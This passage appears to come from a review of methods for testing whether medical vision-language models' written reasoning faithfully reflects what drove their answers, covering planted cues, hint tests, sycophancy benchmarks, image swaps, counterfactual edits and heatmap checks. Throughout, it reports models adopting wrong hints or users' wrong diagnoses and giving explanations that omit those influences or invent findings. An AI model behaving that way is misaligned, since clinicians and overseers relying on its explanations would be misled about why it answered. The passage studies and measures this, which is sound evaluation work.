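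Each model answered a question without a cue and again with one, writing out its reasoning both times. There were five kinds of cue.

| Cue | Location | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist's opinion | Prompt | Another radiologist proposes an answer |
| Leaked answer | Prompt | A statement of what the correct answer is |
| Heat map | Image | Colouring over part of the X-ray |
| Bounding box | Image | A frame around a region |
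| Black box | Image | A black rectangle |

A cue could favour the correct answer or a wrong one, and it counted as flipping the answer if the answers with and without it differed. A language model then scored the reasoning on three measures. Clinical fidelity is high if the reasoning includes the observations that the answer requires and no invented ones. Causal attribution is high if the reasoning cites the cue as an influence on the answer. Confidence calibration compares the tone of the reasoning with its clinical fidelity, so a confident description of an invented effusion counts as overconfident.

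Only causal attribution, of the three, directly concerns faithfulness. Clinical fidelity measures how well an explanation agrees with what an expert would look for. Jacovi and Goldberg argued that such agreement can't show how the model reached its answer.

Four radiologists also scored explanations to check the judge. Moll and colleagues compared the judge's scores with the radiologists' consensus using Kendall's tau-b, which is 1 if two raters put all the explanations in the same order and about 0 if their orders are unrelated. Without ties, two raters with a value of τ agree on the order of a fraction (1 + τ)/2 of all pairs. The last column applies this formula, so it is only a rough guide when scores are tied.

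| Score | Tau-b, judge and radiologists | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Causal attribution | 0.670 | 84% |
| Clinical fidelity | 0.387 | 69% |
| Confidence calibration | 0.091 | 55% |

All three values lie within the range of agreement among the radiologists. For confidence, this means little, because the radiologists hardly agreed with one another about tone either. Moll and colleagues treat the confidence score as exploratory and leave it out of their rankings. Tau-b also compares only the order of the explanations. A judge that scored every explanation 20 points too high would have the same tau-b, so even the good result for attribution does not confirm the absolute scores.

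The scores were low. The proprietary models reached 25.0% on causal attribution and the open models 1.4%, although some open models gave equally accurate answers. The gap was small on clinical fidelity, where the proprietary models scored 36.1% and the open models 31.7%. The proprietary models were all versions of Gemini 2.5, so the results compare one company's models with three open ones (MedGemma, HealthGPT-M3 and LlamaV-o1).

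The CoT-Mediate test also included MedGemma, whose answers followed edits to its reasoning on more than half of the eligible questions. So a model's answers can respond to its written reasoning even though that reasoning rarely includes the other factors that influenced them.

### Naming a cue and relying on it

Both low and high attribution scores can mislead. A high score may arise because the model mentions the colleague's opinion simply because it is in the prompt. If the model mentions it in 60% of the answers that flipped and in 60% of those that didn't, the mention is not evidence that the opinion influenced the answer. Moll and colleagues report flipped and unflipped answers separately, which allows this comparison, and they conclude that acknowledging a cue does not guarantee that the reasoning is grounded.

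The opposite error is to treat every explanation that omits an influence as unfaithful. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without naming the hint. In its experiments, the hint is a sentence at the start of the question that attributes an answer to a Stanford professor. The researchers draw this answer at random from the options the model did not choose without the hint, and they count only the cases in which the model switches to it. The hint may change the reasoning, which may then produce the answer, so the usual rule can be wrong to count reasoning as unfaithful whenever it leaves out the professor.

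In the X-ray example, the colleague's opinion might lead the model to write that the angle at the base of the lung looks blunted, a sign of fluid, and that sentence might lead it to answer "yes". The diagnosis would depend on the stated finding, so concept grounding would hold. Visual grounding would fail because the colleague's opinion, not the image, prompted the finding. A doctor would still be misled about the source of the finding, but not about its role in the answer.

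A planted cue alone can't separate these routes. With an open model, a tester could leave the colleague's opinion in the prompt but start the reply with the reasoning the model wrote before the tester added the cue. If the answer goes back to "no", the cue probably acted through the written reasoning. If it stays at "yes", the cue has another route to the answer.

Naming a cue is also different from resisting it. In *Beyond What They Say*, Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026) counted how often a model did each on the same images. They showed Qwen2.5-VL-7B scenes of coloured polygons and asked what colour one polygon was. Marks on the image indicated a wrong option, and in a further condition a written hint indicated the same option. The table covers 50 scenes that the model answered correctly without cues.

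| Outcome | Marks only | Marks and hint |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the cue and named it | 4 | 43 |
| Followed the cue without naming it | 40 | 6 |
| Resisted the cue and named it | 3 | 0 |
| Resisted the cue without naming it | 3 | 1 |

Adding the hint reduced silent errors from 80% to 12% but raised total errors from 88% to 98%. Of the 49 errors with both cues, 35 came with an explanation that named only the hint, and just 8 came with one that mentioned the marks. A single score for "named a cue" would hide how often the explanations left out the marks. In a hospital, visual omissions matter most because the misleading cue may well be a ruler or a pen mark in the photograph.

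Telling the model to disclose cues didn't fix its errors. When the prompt asked for visual evidence and any cues, silent errors on 40 matched scenes fell from 6 to 0, but the model still chose the endorsed wrong answer on 39 of them. On recoloured photographs, the error rate rose from 83.1% to 95.4% with the same instruction.

Rahimiakbar and colleagues also ran small tests on three newer commercial models, using both cues together.

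| Model | Task | Followed the cue | Followed without naming it |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-6-luna | Art style and visual similarity | 19 of 22 | 19 |
| gpt-6-luna | Polygons | 12 of 34 | 6 |
| claude-haiku-5-5 | Art style and visual similarity | 19 of 21 | 4 |
| claude-haiku-5-5 | Polygons | 15 of 36 | 2 |
| gemini-3.5-flash-lite | Polygons | 20 of 42 | 0 |

On recoloured photographs, gpt-6-luna never followed the cue and claude-haiku-5-5 did so twice in 49 cases. These groups are too small and the procedures too varied to rank the models, and none of the images is medical. But the GPT model's explanations omitted every cue it followed on one task and half of those it followed on another, so a hospital can't assume that a model that discloses cues on a public benchmark will also do so on the hospital's X-rays.

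### Hints to commercial models

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 text-only medical licensing questions from MedQA. The hint test added a line such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B." The table shows the results when the hint was wrong.

| Model | Accuracy without hint | Chose the hinted answer | Fall in accuracy |
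|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 92% | 74% | 65 points |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 86% | 80% | 69 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89% | 85% | 74 points |

Claude's explanations mentioned the wrong hint in 51% of cases, while those of the other two models almost never did, but Claude was no better at resisting the hint. The researchers detected mentions with a keyword search, which may have missed subtle acknowledgements. The hint is phrased as a fact from the person asking, so a model might reasonably give it some weight, though less reasonably present the resulting answer as a conclusion from the patient's symptoms.

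A second test planted a pattern instead of a hint. The prompt contained three solved questions whose correct answer was always option B, followed by a question with a different correct answer. The models chose B only 1% or 2% of the time. No explanation mentioned the pattern, which was appropriate because the pattern had hardly any influence. Counting mentions without checking the answers would have given the models the worst possible score.

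In the third test, Afolabi and colleagues checked whether the evidence cited in an explanation was necessary for the answer. Each model gave up to five reasoning steps, each with an exact quotation from the question. The researchers blacked out one quoted passage at a time and asked the model the question again. Only about 10% of removals changed the answer. This is weak evidence of unfaithfulness, because a patient with five signs of a disease may still have an obvious diagnosis after one is blacked out. The researchers call the result a lower bound on the steps' influence.

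Accuracy fell slightly for all three models, so the removals did more harm than good overall. The paper also concludes that removals improved answers more often than they harmed them, but this needs some care because there were far more right answers to spoil than wrong ones to correct. ChatGPT-5 was right on 92 questions and wrong on 8. The published figures imply that a removal corrected about a third of the 8 wrong answers and spoiled about 5% of the 92 right ones, which is a gain of two or three questions and a loss of four or five.

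### Deference to the user

In ordinary use, the most likely cue is an opinion from the person asking. *EchoBench* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) measured how often 24 vision-language models adopt a user's wrong diagnosis, which researchers call sycophancy. It used 2,122 medical images from 18 clinical departments and 90 prompts, ten for each of nine kinds of bias. In these prompts, a patient might cite a website, a student might cite a professor, or a physician might cite years of experience. The sycophancy rate is the share of answers that match the user's wrong opinion.

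| Model | Accuracy without an opinion | Sycophancy rate |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Med v1.5 | 32.8% | 98.8% |
| MedDr | 52.5% | 58.5% |
| DeepSeek-VL-7B | 48.1% | 38.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56.7% | 46.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 66.3% | 59.2% |

A model may sometimes choose the user's wrong answer even without seeing the user's opinion, and the rate includes those cases. The two columns still give a minimum for deference. For GPT-4.1 they add up to 125.5%, so the opinion must have replaced a correct answer on at least 25.5% of the images. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet the minimum is only 2.7%, although the true figure is probably much higher. LLaVA-Med lost at least 31.5 of its 32.8 percentage points of accuracy, so a wrong opinion replaced nearly all its correct answers.

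Yuan and colleagues kept only prompts that had worked in preliminary trials, so the rates come from a harder test than a typical consultation. The models deferred more often in departments where they were less accurate to begin with. Three changes to the prompt, including a few worked examples of how to handle a wrong opinion, reduced deference without lowering accuracy.

EchoBench's prompts vary in wording as well as in the speaker's authority, so they can't isolate the effect of a title, unlike Bhowal and Mahanta's comparison of identical text under different headings. The models also had to reply with a single letter, so EchoBench covers only the first half of a planted-cue test, which measures how easily a user can change the answer. To check whether the explanation mentions the user's influence, a tester has to ask for an explanation and score it.

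### Misleading captions and consistent reasoning

The misleading captions and false openings lowered accuracy less in closed models than in the five open ones. Zhao and colleagues tested o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview on the same everyday images, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was affected least. Adding a disclaimer to the false text often brought accuracy almost back to normal. The two groups were not tested in quite the same way, because the researchers could not insert a false opening into a closed model's reasoning and had to tell the model to begin with it.

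The closed models' responses often mentioned that the caption and the image disagreed. Some responses also included attempts to reconcile the two, and one described a cooler as a "bucket" to fit the caption. The clinical equivalent would be describing a normal shadow as consolidation because the referral letter mentions pneumonia.

Zhao and colleagues note that they use "faithfulness" in a narrower sense than Jacovi and Goldberg. They count a reply as faithful if the conclusion of its reasoning matches its final answer. This test catches a reply that reasons to "left" and then answers "right", but it misses the cooler case, because a model that follows the caption, redescribes the object and answers accordingly is still consistent.

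On this measure, the open models that best withstood false openings were the least consistent. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers raised accuracy, but the answers became less consistent with the reasoning as training went on. Rewarding consistency reversed this decline. However, when the researchers combined that reward with misleading training examples, training became unstable and the models risked learning shortcuts.

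Inconsistent reasoning might still alert a reader to a cue that the explanation leaves out. *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2025), for example, describes vision-language models whose reasoning abruptly switches to the biased answer, with or without a justification.

### Comparing each concept's effect with how often explanations name it

A planted cue tests one artificial influence, while *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) tests the influence of facts already in the question. In one example, GPT-3.5 was asked to choose between a man and a woman for a nursing job. It chose the woman 74% of the time, and still chose the woman 70% of the time after the researchers swapped the candidates' genders. Its explanations cited age, skills and character, but never gender.

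The method compares two numbers for every concept. The causal effect (CE) is the average change in the model's answers when the tester changes that concept and nothing else:

CE(x, C) = average over c′ of D(P(Y | x with C = c′) ‖ P(Y | x)).

Here x is the question, C the concept, c′ an alternative value and Y the answer. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) ln[p(y)/q(y)], which is zero if the two sets of answer probabilities are the same and grows as they move apart. The explanation-implied effect (EE) is the probability that an explanation presents the concept as an influence, averaged over the original question and its edited versions:

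EE(x, C) = average over c of P(explanation names C | x with C = c).

The faithfulness of the explanations for question x is the Pearson correlation between CE and EE across the concepts in x. It is close to 1 if the explanations name influential concepts often and uninfluential ones rarely, and negative if they tend to do the reverse.

Suppose a written case describes a mole with a blue-whitish veil and irregular streaks on a 70-year-old patient, and a model answers "melanoma" 90% of the time and "nevus" 10%. The tester removes one fact at a time from the case.

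| Fact removed | Melanoma / nevus afterwards | CE | EE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veil | 60% / 40% | 0.311 | 0.90 |
| Streaks | 88% / 12% | 0.002 | 0.80 |
| Age | 70% / 30% | 0.154 | 0.10 |

For the veil, CE is 0.6 ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.1) = 0.311. The correlation between the last two columns is only 0.13 because the explanations often mention streaks, which barely affect the answer, and leave out age, which does affect it. If the explanations mentioned age 80% of the time and streaks 10%, the correlation would be 0.91.

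Matton and colleagues applied the method to 30 patient cases from MedQA. GPT-4o listed the concepts in each case and wrote versions with one concept removed. Each tested model then answered every version 50 times. Because 50 answers give a noisy estimate, the researchers used a statistical model to pool information across the dataset, assuming that concepts of the same type, such as symptoms or clinical tests, have effects of similar size.

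GPT-3.5 scored 0.50, GPT-4o 0.34 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.30. The 90% intervals are wide (0.18 to 0.77 for GPT-3.5 and 0.01 to 0.59 for Claude), so the order of the models is uncertain.

Individual cases are more informative than the averages. In one, Claude was asked for the best long-term treatment for a 19-year-old woman who had collapsed at cheerleading practice, denied being underweight and refused food. Her mental state on arrival affected Claude's answer more than any other concept (an effect of 0.32), but none of the explanations mentioned it. Nearly all of them cited her vital signs and her refusal of treatment, which had effects of 0.07 and 0.10. A clinician who used these explanations to look for mistakes would check the wrong concepts.

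The correlation does not measure the overall size of the effects. For GPT-4o, the same three concepts had effects of only 0.02 to 0.04, so the score for this case depends partly on differences that hardly matter. The test can also miss concepts that go together. If either of two facts is enough for the diagnosis, removing either one alone changes nothing, so both appear irrelevant. Matton and colleagues suggest removing several concepts at once to address this. They also report occasional errors in GPT-4o's edits.

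### What would have to change for images

In a written case, the tester can delete the sentence about a veil and leave the model without information about it. A photograph cannot be edited to leave the veil unspecified. Painting normal-looking skin over it changes "present" to "absent", and covering the area with a grey patch adds a new cue. For images, CE would therefore have to measure the effect of changing a finding from present to absent. A dermatologist would also have to confirm that the edit left the pigment network underneath intact.

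The explanations must be able to omit findings. CBVLM records a value for each of the five Derm7pt concepts every time, so if a listed concept counts as named, EE is 1 for all five and the correlation is undefined. The developer would need to ask which findings mattered for the diagnosis.

Testing five findings requires six versions of each image, the original and five edits, which means 300 replies at 50 per version. Thirty lesions would take 9,000 replies, which is feasible, but also 150 edited photographs. The two-step method is easier to start with because its language model reads only a list of words. A tester can apply the text version of this test to that list, although the result would cover only the diagnostic step.

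The choice of test depends on which two situations the developer needs to tell apart.

| Test | Can separate | Cannot separate |
|---|---|---|
| Planted cue with scored reasoning | Disclosed and undisclosed influence | Influence through the written reasoning and influence by another route |
| Count of followed and named cues | Better disclosure and better resistance | A mention that reports influence and one that merely repeats the prompt |
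| Sycophancy rate | Models that adopt wrong opinions often and rarely | Honest and misleading explanations |
| Consistency of reasoning and answer | Answers that fit the reasoning and answers that contradict it | Reasoning that produced the answer and reasoning that merely agrees with it |
| Removal of cited evidence | Evidence that the answer needs and evidence it can do without | Irrelevant evidence and evidence with a backup |
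| CE compared with EE | Findings that explanations cite too often and too rarely | The effects of findings that occur together |

All these tests require someone to list the possible influences in advance. In the invented hospital that circles suspicious lesions in purple ink, a tester who doesn't think of the ink won't plant it as a cue or include it among the concepts. The explanations could then pass every test in the table.

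## Checking whether the stated findings come from the image

Replacing the image tests a model without the tester having to guess what influences it. If a model still reports a pleural effusion when given a blank image, that finding did not come from the X-ray. CoT-Mediate used a grey image to measure how much a model relies on text, and the same replacement can show how much it relies on the image.

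### Blank and swapped images

*Beyond Accuracy* (Zafar, Murali and Vashist, 2026) tested three versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. One had no medical fine-tuning. The other two were trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers, one on text-only medical questions and one on questions with images. Each version answered every question with the question's original image, with a plain grey image, and with a random image from the same benchmark. The test used 100 questions each from PathVQA (microscope slides), PMC-VQA (many kinds of medical image), SLAKE and VQA-RAD (both radiology).

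The study uses four main measures:

- The visual reliance score (VRS) is accuracy with the correct image minus accuracy with the swapped image.
- The blank drop is accuracy with the correct image minus accuracy with the grey image.
- Image sensitivity (IS) is the share of answers that change after the swap, whether or not they were right.
- The hallucinated visual reasoning rate (HVRR) is the share of replies that describe something in the image although the answer stays the same after the swap.

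A program detects these descriptions by looking for observational words such as "shows", "left" or "irregular" in statements that add something to the question.

The following invented results for 100 questions show how the measures relate.

| | Right with swapped image | Wrong with swapped image | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right with correct image | 42 | 18 | 60 |
| Wrong with correct image | 8 | 32 | 40 |
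| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

VRS is 60 − 50, or 10 points. The swap changed the answers to the 26 questions (18 + 8) that the model got right only once. Suppose it also changed 9 of the 32 answers that were wrong both times, from one wrong option to another. Then 35 of the 100 answers changed, so IS is 35%, and 65 stayed the same. If 75 replies describe something in the image, and the answer stayed the same in 45 of those, HVRR is 45 out of 100, or 45%.

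Of the replies with a visual description, 45/75 (60%) kept the same answer. The study's formula for HVRR divides by all replies, while the pseudocode in its appendix divides only by those with a description. The published values follow the formula. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* uses the same metric names but defines them differently. Its IS counts unchanged answers, so a high value means low sensitivity.

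The table gives the averages over the four benchmarks.

| Version | Accuracy | VRS (points) | IS | Replies describing the image | HVRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No medical training | 56.5% | 12.7 | 48.2% | 68% | 38% |
| Trained on text | 56.2% | 10.5 | 50.0% | 74% | 40% |
| Trained on images and text | 58.8% | 10.0 | 39.8% | 70% | 43% |

Zafar and colleagues conclude that training with images made the model more accurate but less dependent on the image. On PMC-VQA, accuracy rose from 50% to 57% with the correct images and from 25% to 44% with the wrong ones, so the model had mostly become better at answering without the relevant image.

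The VQA-RAD results are harder to interpret. Training with images reduced IS, the share of answers that changed when the image changed, from 43% to 29%. But it raised VRS, the net gain in accuracy from using the correct image, from 9 to 17 points. Zafar and colleagues treat the lower IS as a loss of grounding, but the model may just have changed its answers arbitrarily less often.

A model can read two X-rays correctly and give the same answer for both, so it goes too far to say, as they do, that the 60.2% of answers that did not change "ignore image content entirely". Suppose the question is whether the heart is enlarged, and half the X-rays in the set show an enlarged heart. A perfect reader would give the same answer for two random X-rays half the time, so its IS would be 50%. IS can be used to compare models on the same questions, but no fixed value separates good models from bad ones.

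Results for single benchmarks are also imprecise. On PathVQA, the text-trained version was right 65% of the time with the wrong slides and 56% with the correct ones. This gives a VRS of −9 points, with a 95% interval from −21 to +5, so the difference may be due to chance.

HVRR compares answers, not findings, so it tests a concept-based explanation only indirectly. In one example, the question was whether the liver looked normal, and a chest X-ray replaced the abdominal CT scan. The text-trained version wrote that a chest X-ray does not show the liver in detail, then described the liver as normal in size and shape. That finding was clearly invented. But HVRR would also count a reply as hallucinated if the model described the new image correctly and still gave the same answer, which could happen.

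With CBVLM, a developer can test each concept directly by replacing the image. If dermatologists labelled the original lesion as having a veil, the replacement should show a lesion without one, so that a model that uses the image has to change its output. The developer should keep the demonstrations that RICES chose for the original lesion. If the output is still "present", it may come from the labels in those demonstrations or from a general tendency to choose that option.

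Swapping whole images can't show which part of the image mattered. In the invented hospital, replacing a melanoma circled in purple ink with an ordinary mole removes both the veil and the ink, so a model whose veil findings depended only on the ink would still pass the test.

### Editing the feature that an explanation cites

A more precise test changes only what the explanation cites in the image. *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations* (Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar, 2025) presents a four-step method for doing this, called EDCT.

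1. The LVLM answers a question about an image and then explains its answer. Asked about a man's job, for example, it might answer "doctor" and cite the stethoscope around his neck.
2. A language model picks out the cited feature and writes an editing instruction, such as replacing the stethoscope with red headphones.
3. An image editor carries out the instruction and should leave everything else unchanged.
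4. The LVLM answers and explains again with the edited image. A language model judges whether the new answer fits the edit and whether the new explanation reflects it.

Each judgement is 0 or 1, and the counterfactual consistency score is their product. If the new answer is "sound engineer" but the explanation still mentions a stethoscope, the score is 0.

The test used 120 questions about everyday photographs. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.67 on average, and four open models scored between 0.44 and 0.56. The result depends heavily on which model extracts the features and judges the replies. Gemini 2.5 Flash's score fell from 0.67 to 0.56 when Qwen3-235B did both instead of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Using a different image editor changed the score by at most 0.03.

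The original rule also requires the answer to change whenever the cited feature changes. But a man in a white coat on a hospital ward is probably still a doctor even after his stethoscope is removed. *EDCT-Bench* (Ding, Vasa and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the test, accepts an unchanged answer if the remaining evidence supports it and the new explanation no longer cites the removed feature. In one failure, a model still mentioned a racket's strings after the editor had replaced them with a solid surface.

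The later version also checks automatically that each edit changes more than 10% of the pixels in the target region and less than 30% of those outside it. The second limit would be too loose for a chest X-ray, where changing that much of the background could add or remove another finding. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.60 on 300 everyday, driving and spatial scenes, and five open models scored 0.44 to 0.57. Ding and colleagues regard a failure as evidence of unfaithfulness, but a pass means only that the test found no inconsistency.

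When an image editor removes an object, a model's answer may change merely because the editor redrew the picture. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) controls for this by also running each image through the editor with an instruction to preserve its content. Across eight open models, removing an object changed the answer probabilities more than this control did. Automatic filters rejected about 60% of the candidate edits. Annotators checked 60 of the remaining image pairs and judged that the editor had removed the right object 93% of the time.

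The explanations in that study often left out an object whose removal had changed the probabilities a lot and mentioned objects that had little effect. Explanations written after the answer matched the measured effects better than reasoning written before it. This study also used everyday images, but its result is a reason not to assume that asking for findings before the answer makes them more faithful.

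Medical images are harder to edit realistically, and a clinician has to check the results. Findings are also harder to isolate than objects. An effusion hides the lung behind it, so removing the effusion requires inventing the hidden lung, and an enlarged heart is defined by its width relative to the chest. *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* (Xiong, Jin and colleagues, 2026) says that chest X-rays are the only medical images with both public expert annotations of regions and a public editor that can change one region at a time.

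### Removing a finding from a chest X-ray

Xiong and colleagues took 6,170 findings that experts had marked with boxes in three datasets. For each finding, they asked six open LVLMs, "Is there evidence of [finding] in the image?" When a model answered correctly, they used the image editor RadEdit to produce three altered X-rays.

| Edited area | Instruction to RadEdit | Answer if the model relied on the boxed area |
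|---|---|---|
| Inside the box | No [finding] | Changes to "no" |
| Outside the box | No [finding] | Stays "yes" |
| Outside the box | No abnormality | Stays "yes" |

The edits outside the box can reveal influences the tester never thought of. In the invented hospital, repainting everything around the lesion would remove the ink, and a model that relied on the ink would change its answer.

The table covers direct answers, without written reasoning. The last three columns show the share of correct answers that passed all three edits.

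| Model | Correct, ImaGenome | Passed, ImaGenome | Passed, VinDr-CXR | Passed, PadChest-GR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-4B | 84.7% | 3.5% | 8.7% | 5.8% |
| Gemma3-12B | 76.5% | 9.0% | 7.2% | 6.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 50.5% | 14.8% | 5.4% | 9.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 41.4% | 9.4% | 9.2% | 9.3% |
| MedGemma-4B | 57.9% | 34.3% | 9.7% | 12.7% |
| MedGemma1.5-4B | 66.3% | 24.3% | 7.6% | 9.3% |

Gemma3-4B was the most accurate model on ImaGenome but had the lowest share of answers that passed. Every question was about a finding that experts had marked as present, so "yes" was always correct. A model that answers "yes" to nearly everything would therefore have high accuracy but rarely pass.

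An answer can also fail the edits even if it is well grounded. If RadEdit leaves traces of an effusion, a model that still answers "yes" may be right. Repainting the whole background is a drastic change that could affect even an answer that depended on the box. A model that judges heart size relative to the width of the chest also needs the background. The true share of grounded answers is therefore probably higher than the share in the table.

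Comparisons between models are more reliable because every model was tested with the same editing method. MedGemma-4B passed almost ten times as often as Gemma3-4B on ImaGenome, which suggests that medical training improved its grounding. But the advantage was about twofold on PadChest-GR and only one percentage point on VinDr-CXR, so its size depends a lot on the dataset.

### Testing heatmaps against radiologists' markings

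Developers often use a heatmap as a quick indication of which image region mattered. Many heatmaps for LVLMs show attention, the weight that the model gives to each image patch while it processes the text. The model may give a patch high attention without that patch affecting the answer, so a bright spot over the heart does not by itself show that the finding "enlarged heart" came from that region.

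In *Attention Without Grounding*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) tested chest X-ray heatmaps from several LVLMs, including the original MedGemma-4B and versions of it fine-tuned to give more stable answers when a question is reworded.

The researchers first compared the brightest tenth of each attention map with radiologists' boxes on 637 PadChest cases. For the original MedGemma, coverage was 0.037 for the true boxes and higher for control boxes that the researchers had shifted (0.042), moved far away (0.052) or given a random size (0.048). The maps were therefore no better than chance at finding the true box. Without the control boxes, their occasional overlap with the true box might have looked like a partial success.

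Next they measured how much of each heatmap lay inside radiologists' outlines of findings on 643 CheXlocalize samples. The highest share for any method and LVLM was 21.4%. This should be compared with chance, which depends on the size of the outlines. When the researchers shuffled the pairings as a control, the share fell to 14.8%. The heatmap thus contained some information about location, unlike the attention map in the box test.

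Sadanandan and Behzadan used two ordinary chest X-ray classifiers, DenseNet121 and ResNet50, as positive controls. Both did significantly better than the shuffled control on every measure, and the researchers conclude that the failure is specific to the LVLMs' heatmaps. The contrast is less clear in the published numbers. One classifier placed 20.9% of its heatmap inside the outlines, slightly less than the best LVLM. In another test, which restores an image piece by piece in the order given by its heatmap, DenseNet121's order scored 0.024 higher than a random order on a scale from 0 to 1. The LVLMs' differences were at most 0.024, and one may have been about that large.

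### Hiding one patch at a time

A heatmap may miss a radiologist's outline because the model relied on something else. Patch occlusion tests this by measuring which parts of the image affect the answer. Sadanandan and Behzadan divided each X-ray into a 16 × 16 grid, covered one patch at a time in grey and reran the model, which takes 256 runs per image. The effect of a patch is

δ = m(original) − m(patch covered),

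where m is the margin by which the model favours its answer. A positive δ means that covering the patch weakened the answer.

They then calculated the Spearman correlation between attention and δ over all patches. Like Kendall's tau-b, it compares two rankings on a scale from −1 to 1. The table also shows how much of the occlusion effect and of the attention fell inside the radiologist's box.

| Model | Correlation | Occlusion effect in box | Attention in box |
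|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B, original | −0.098 | 14.8% | 8.7% |
| MedGemma-4B, five layers fine-tuned | −0.050 | 14.7% | 8.5% |
| MedGemma-4B, all layers fine-tuned | −0.168 | 18.0% | 9.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B (8 × 8 grid) | −0.117 | 3.1% | 19.8% |
| LLaVA-RAD | +0.137 | 0.5% | 6.6% |

Qwen3-VL-8B is the clearest example of how judging heatmaps by eye can mislead. Almost 20% of its attention fell inside the box around the marked finding, more than for any other model in the table, but the box accounted for only 3% of the occlusion effect. A radiologist would find this heatmap the most convincing, although the finding had little influence on the answer.

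Only LLaVA-RAD had a positive correlation, but it gave the same answer without the image 99.1% of the time. Its answers hardly depended on any patch, so the correlation is between its attention and patch effects that are almost all near zero. A heatmap test therefore needs to start by checking whether the answers change when the image is blank.

The negative correlations are too small to show that attention systematically highlights the wrong patches. On VinDr-CXR, the MedGemma correlations were slightly positive, between 0.05 and 0.06. On PadChest, they became more negative, between −0.20 and −0.26, when the researchers ignored whether covering a patch had weakened or strengthened the answer. The sign depends on the dataset and the calculation, but the attention map would have been a poor guide to which patches affected the answer in all of these cases.

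Grey patches don't occur in real X-rays, so a model may react to them as well as to the missing tissue. The researchers checked other fills and found no positive correlation with any of them. A more serious problem is that an enlarged heart covers many patches, so each one can appear unimportant even though the heart as a whole determines the answer. A finding smaller than a patch is also hard to separate from its surroundings. The occlusion results don't include the two classifiers, so we don't know how well this test works on a model with good localization.

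Hiding the whole box avoids the problem with large findings. Sadanandan and Behzadan did this for CheXagent-2-3b, a chest X-ray model that does not expose the attention they needed, and compared the effect with that of hiding a random region of the same size. On PadChest, the two effects on the answer margin differed by only 0.038 (95% interval −0.025 to 0.100). On VinDr-CXR, they differed by 0.568 with a grey fill and 0.692 with blurring, so the grey colour of the patch did not cause the difference.

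CheXagent's answers thus depended on the marked region in one dataset but not detectably in the other. The researchers suggest that the VinDr-CXR annotations are closer to the model's training data. As with the disclosure of cues, a hospital has to repeat the test on its own images.

### Heatmaps for answers with a known cause

The answers that passed the check using RadEdit's edits are better for testing heatmaps, because the boxed region is known to have affected those answers. Xiong and colleagues used 1,880 of these answers to compare eleven existing methods, scoring each by the overlap (IoU) between its highlighted region and the box. None worked well on all three datasets. Gradient-weighted attention scored 39% on ImaGenome by highlighting almost everything, but only 8% on VinDr-CXR, where the findings were smaller. When asked for the coordinates of its own evidence, the LVLM scored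 8%, 2% and 8% on the three datasets.

Their own method, MedFocus, covers whole anatomical regions, such as the left lung or the heart, instead of small patches. It picks the region whose removal most reduces the probability of the model's original output. It doesn't require retraining the LVLM and takes 1.65 seconds per image. Its overlap with the boxes was 54% on ImaGenome, 15% on VinDr-CXR and 33% on PadChest-GR, the highest of any method on each dataset.

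In a control experiment, the original answer's average probability was 0.22 after covering the region MedFocus picked and 0.57 after covering a region of the same size elsewhere. This comparison is partly circular, because MedFocus selects regions that have a large effect when covered. The overlap with experts' boxes is better evidence. MedFocus also names anatomy rather than findings, so it could show that the answer "effusion" depended on the left lung, but not that the model had recognised fluid.

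### Adding boxes and descriptions to the prompt

If a model's findings depend too little on the image, a developer can try to direct it to the relevant region without retraining. *Better Eyes, Better Thoughts* tests two ways to do this, which are giving the region's coordinates as text in the prompt and adding a description of the image by an expert-level model.

The aids are meant to fix a problem with written reasoning. On average over five medical benchmarks, all seven models tested were less accurate when they reasoned step by step than when they answered directly. The loss ranged from 1.4 points for Grok-4-fast to 14.3 for Hulu-Med-7B, and Gemini-3-Flash lost 5.1. The researchers attribute this to the model having to put a subtle finding into words first, so that its reasoning builds on any mistake in the description. As support, they found that blurring the image or replacing it with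 a black one reduced accuracy more when the model reasoned than when it answered directly.

They tested the aids together on SLAKE, the only one of the five benchmarks with boxes. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Model | Direct, no aids | Direct, both aids | Reasoning, no aids | Reasoning, both aids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 71.91 | 84.35 | 66.16 | 84.45 |
| InternVL3-8B | 73.99 | 85.11 | 68.71 | 85.29 |
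| Lingshu-7B | 82.00 | 85.57 | 75.77 | 85.77 |
| Hulu-Med-7B | 87.37 | 88.50 | 63.24 | 77.85 |

With both descriptions and boxes, the accuracy of reasoning rose by 10 to 18 points and caught up with that of direct answers for three of the four models. Descriptions alone raised it by 15.1 points for Qwen3-VL-8B but only 2.7 for Lingshu-7B. Boxes alone added about 7 points for InternVL3-8B and Lingshu-7B, and 9 for Hulu-Med-7B.

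These gains don't show better visual grounding, because an expert description may contain the answer. If it mentions fluid at the base of the left lung, the LVLM can report an effusion without using the X-ray, so the aid may make it rely less on the image. Accuracy fell when the researchers supplied wrong boxes and descriptions, which confirms that the models used the aids but not that they used the image better. The only direct evidence is one example in which attention shifted after the researchers added the aids, and attention is a poor guide to what affects an answer.

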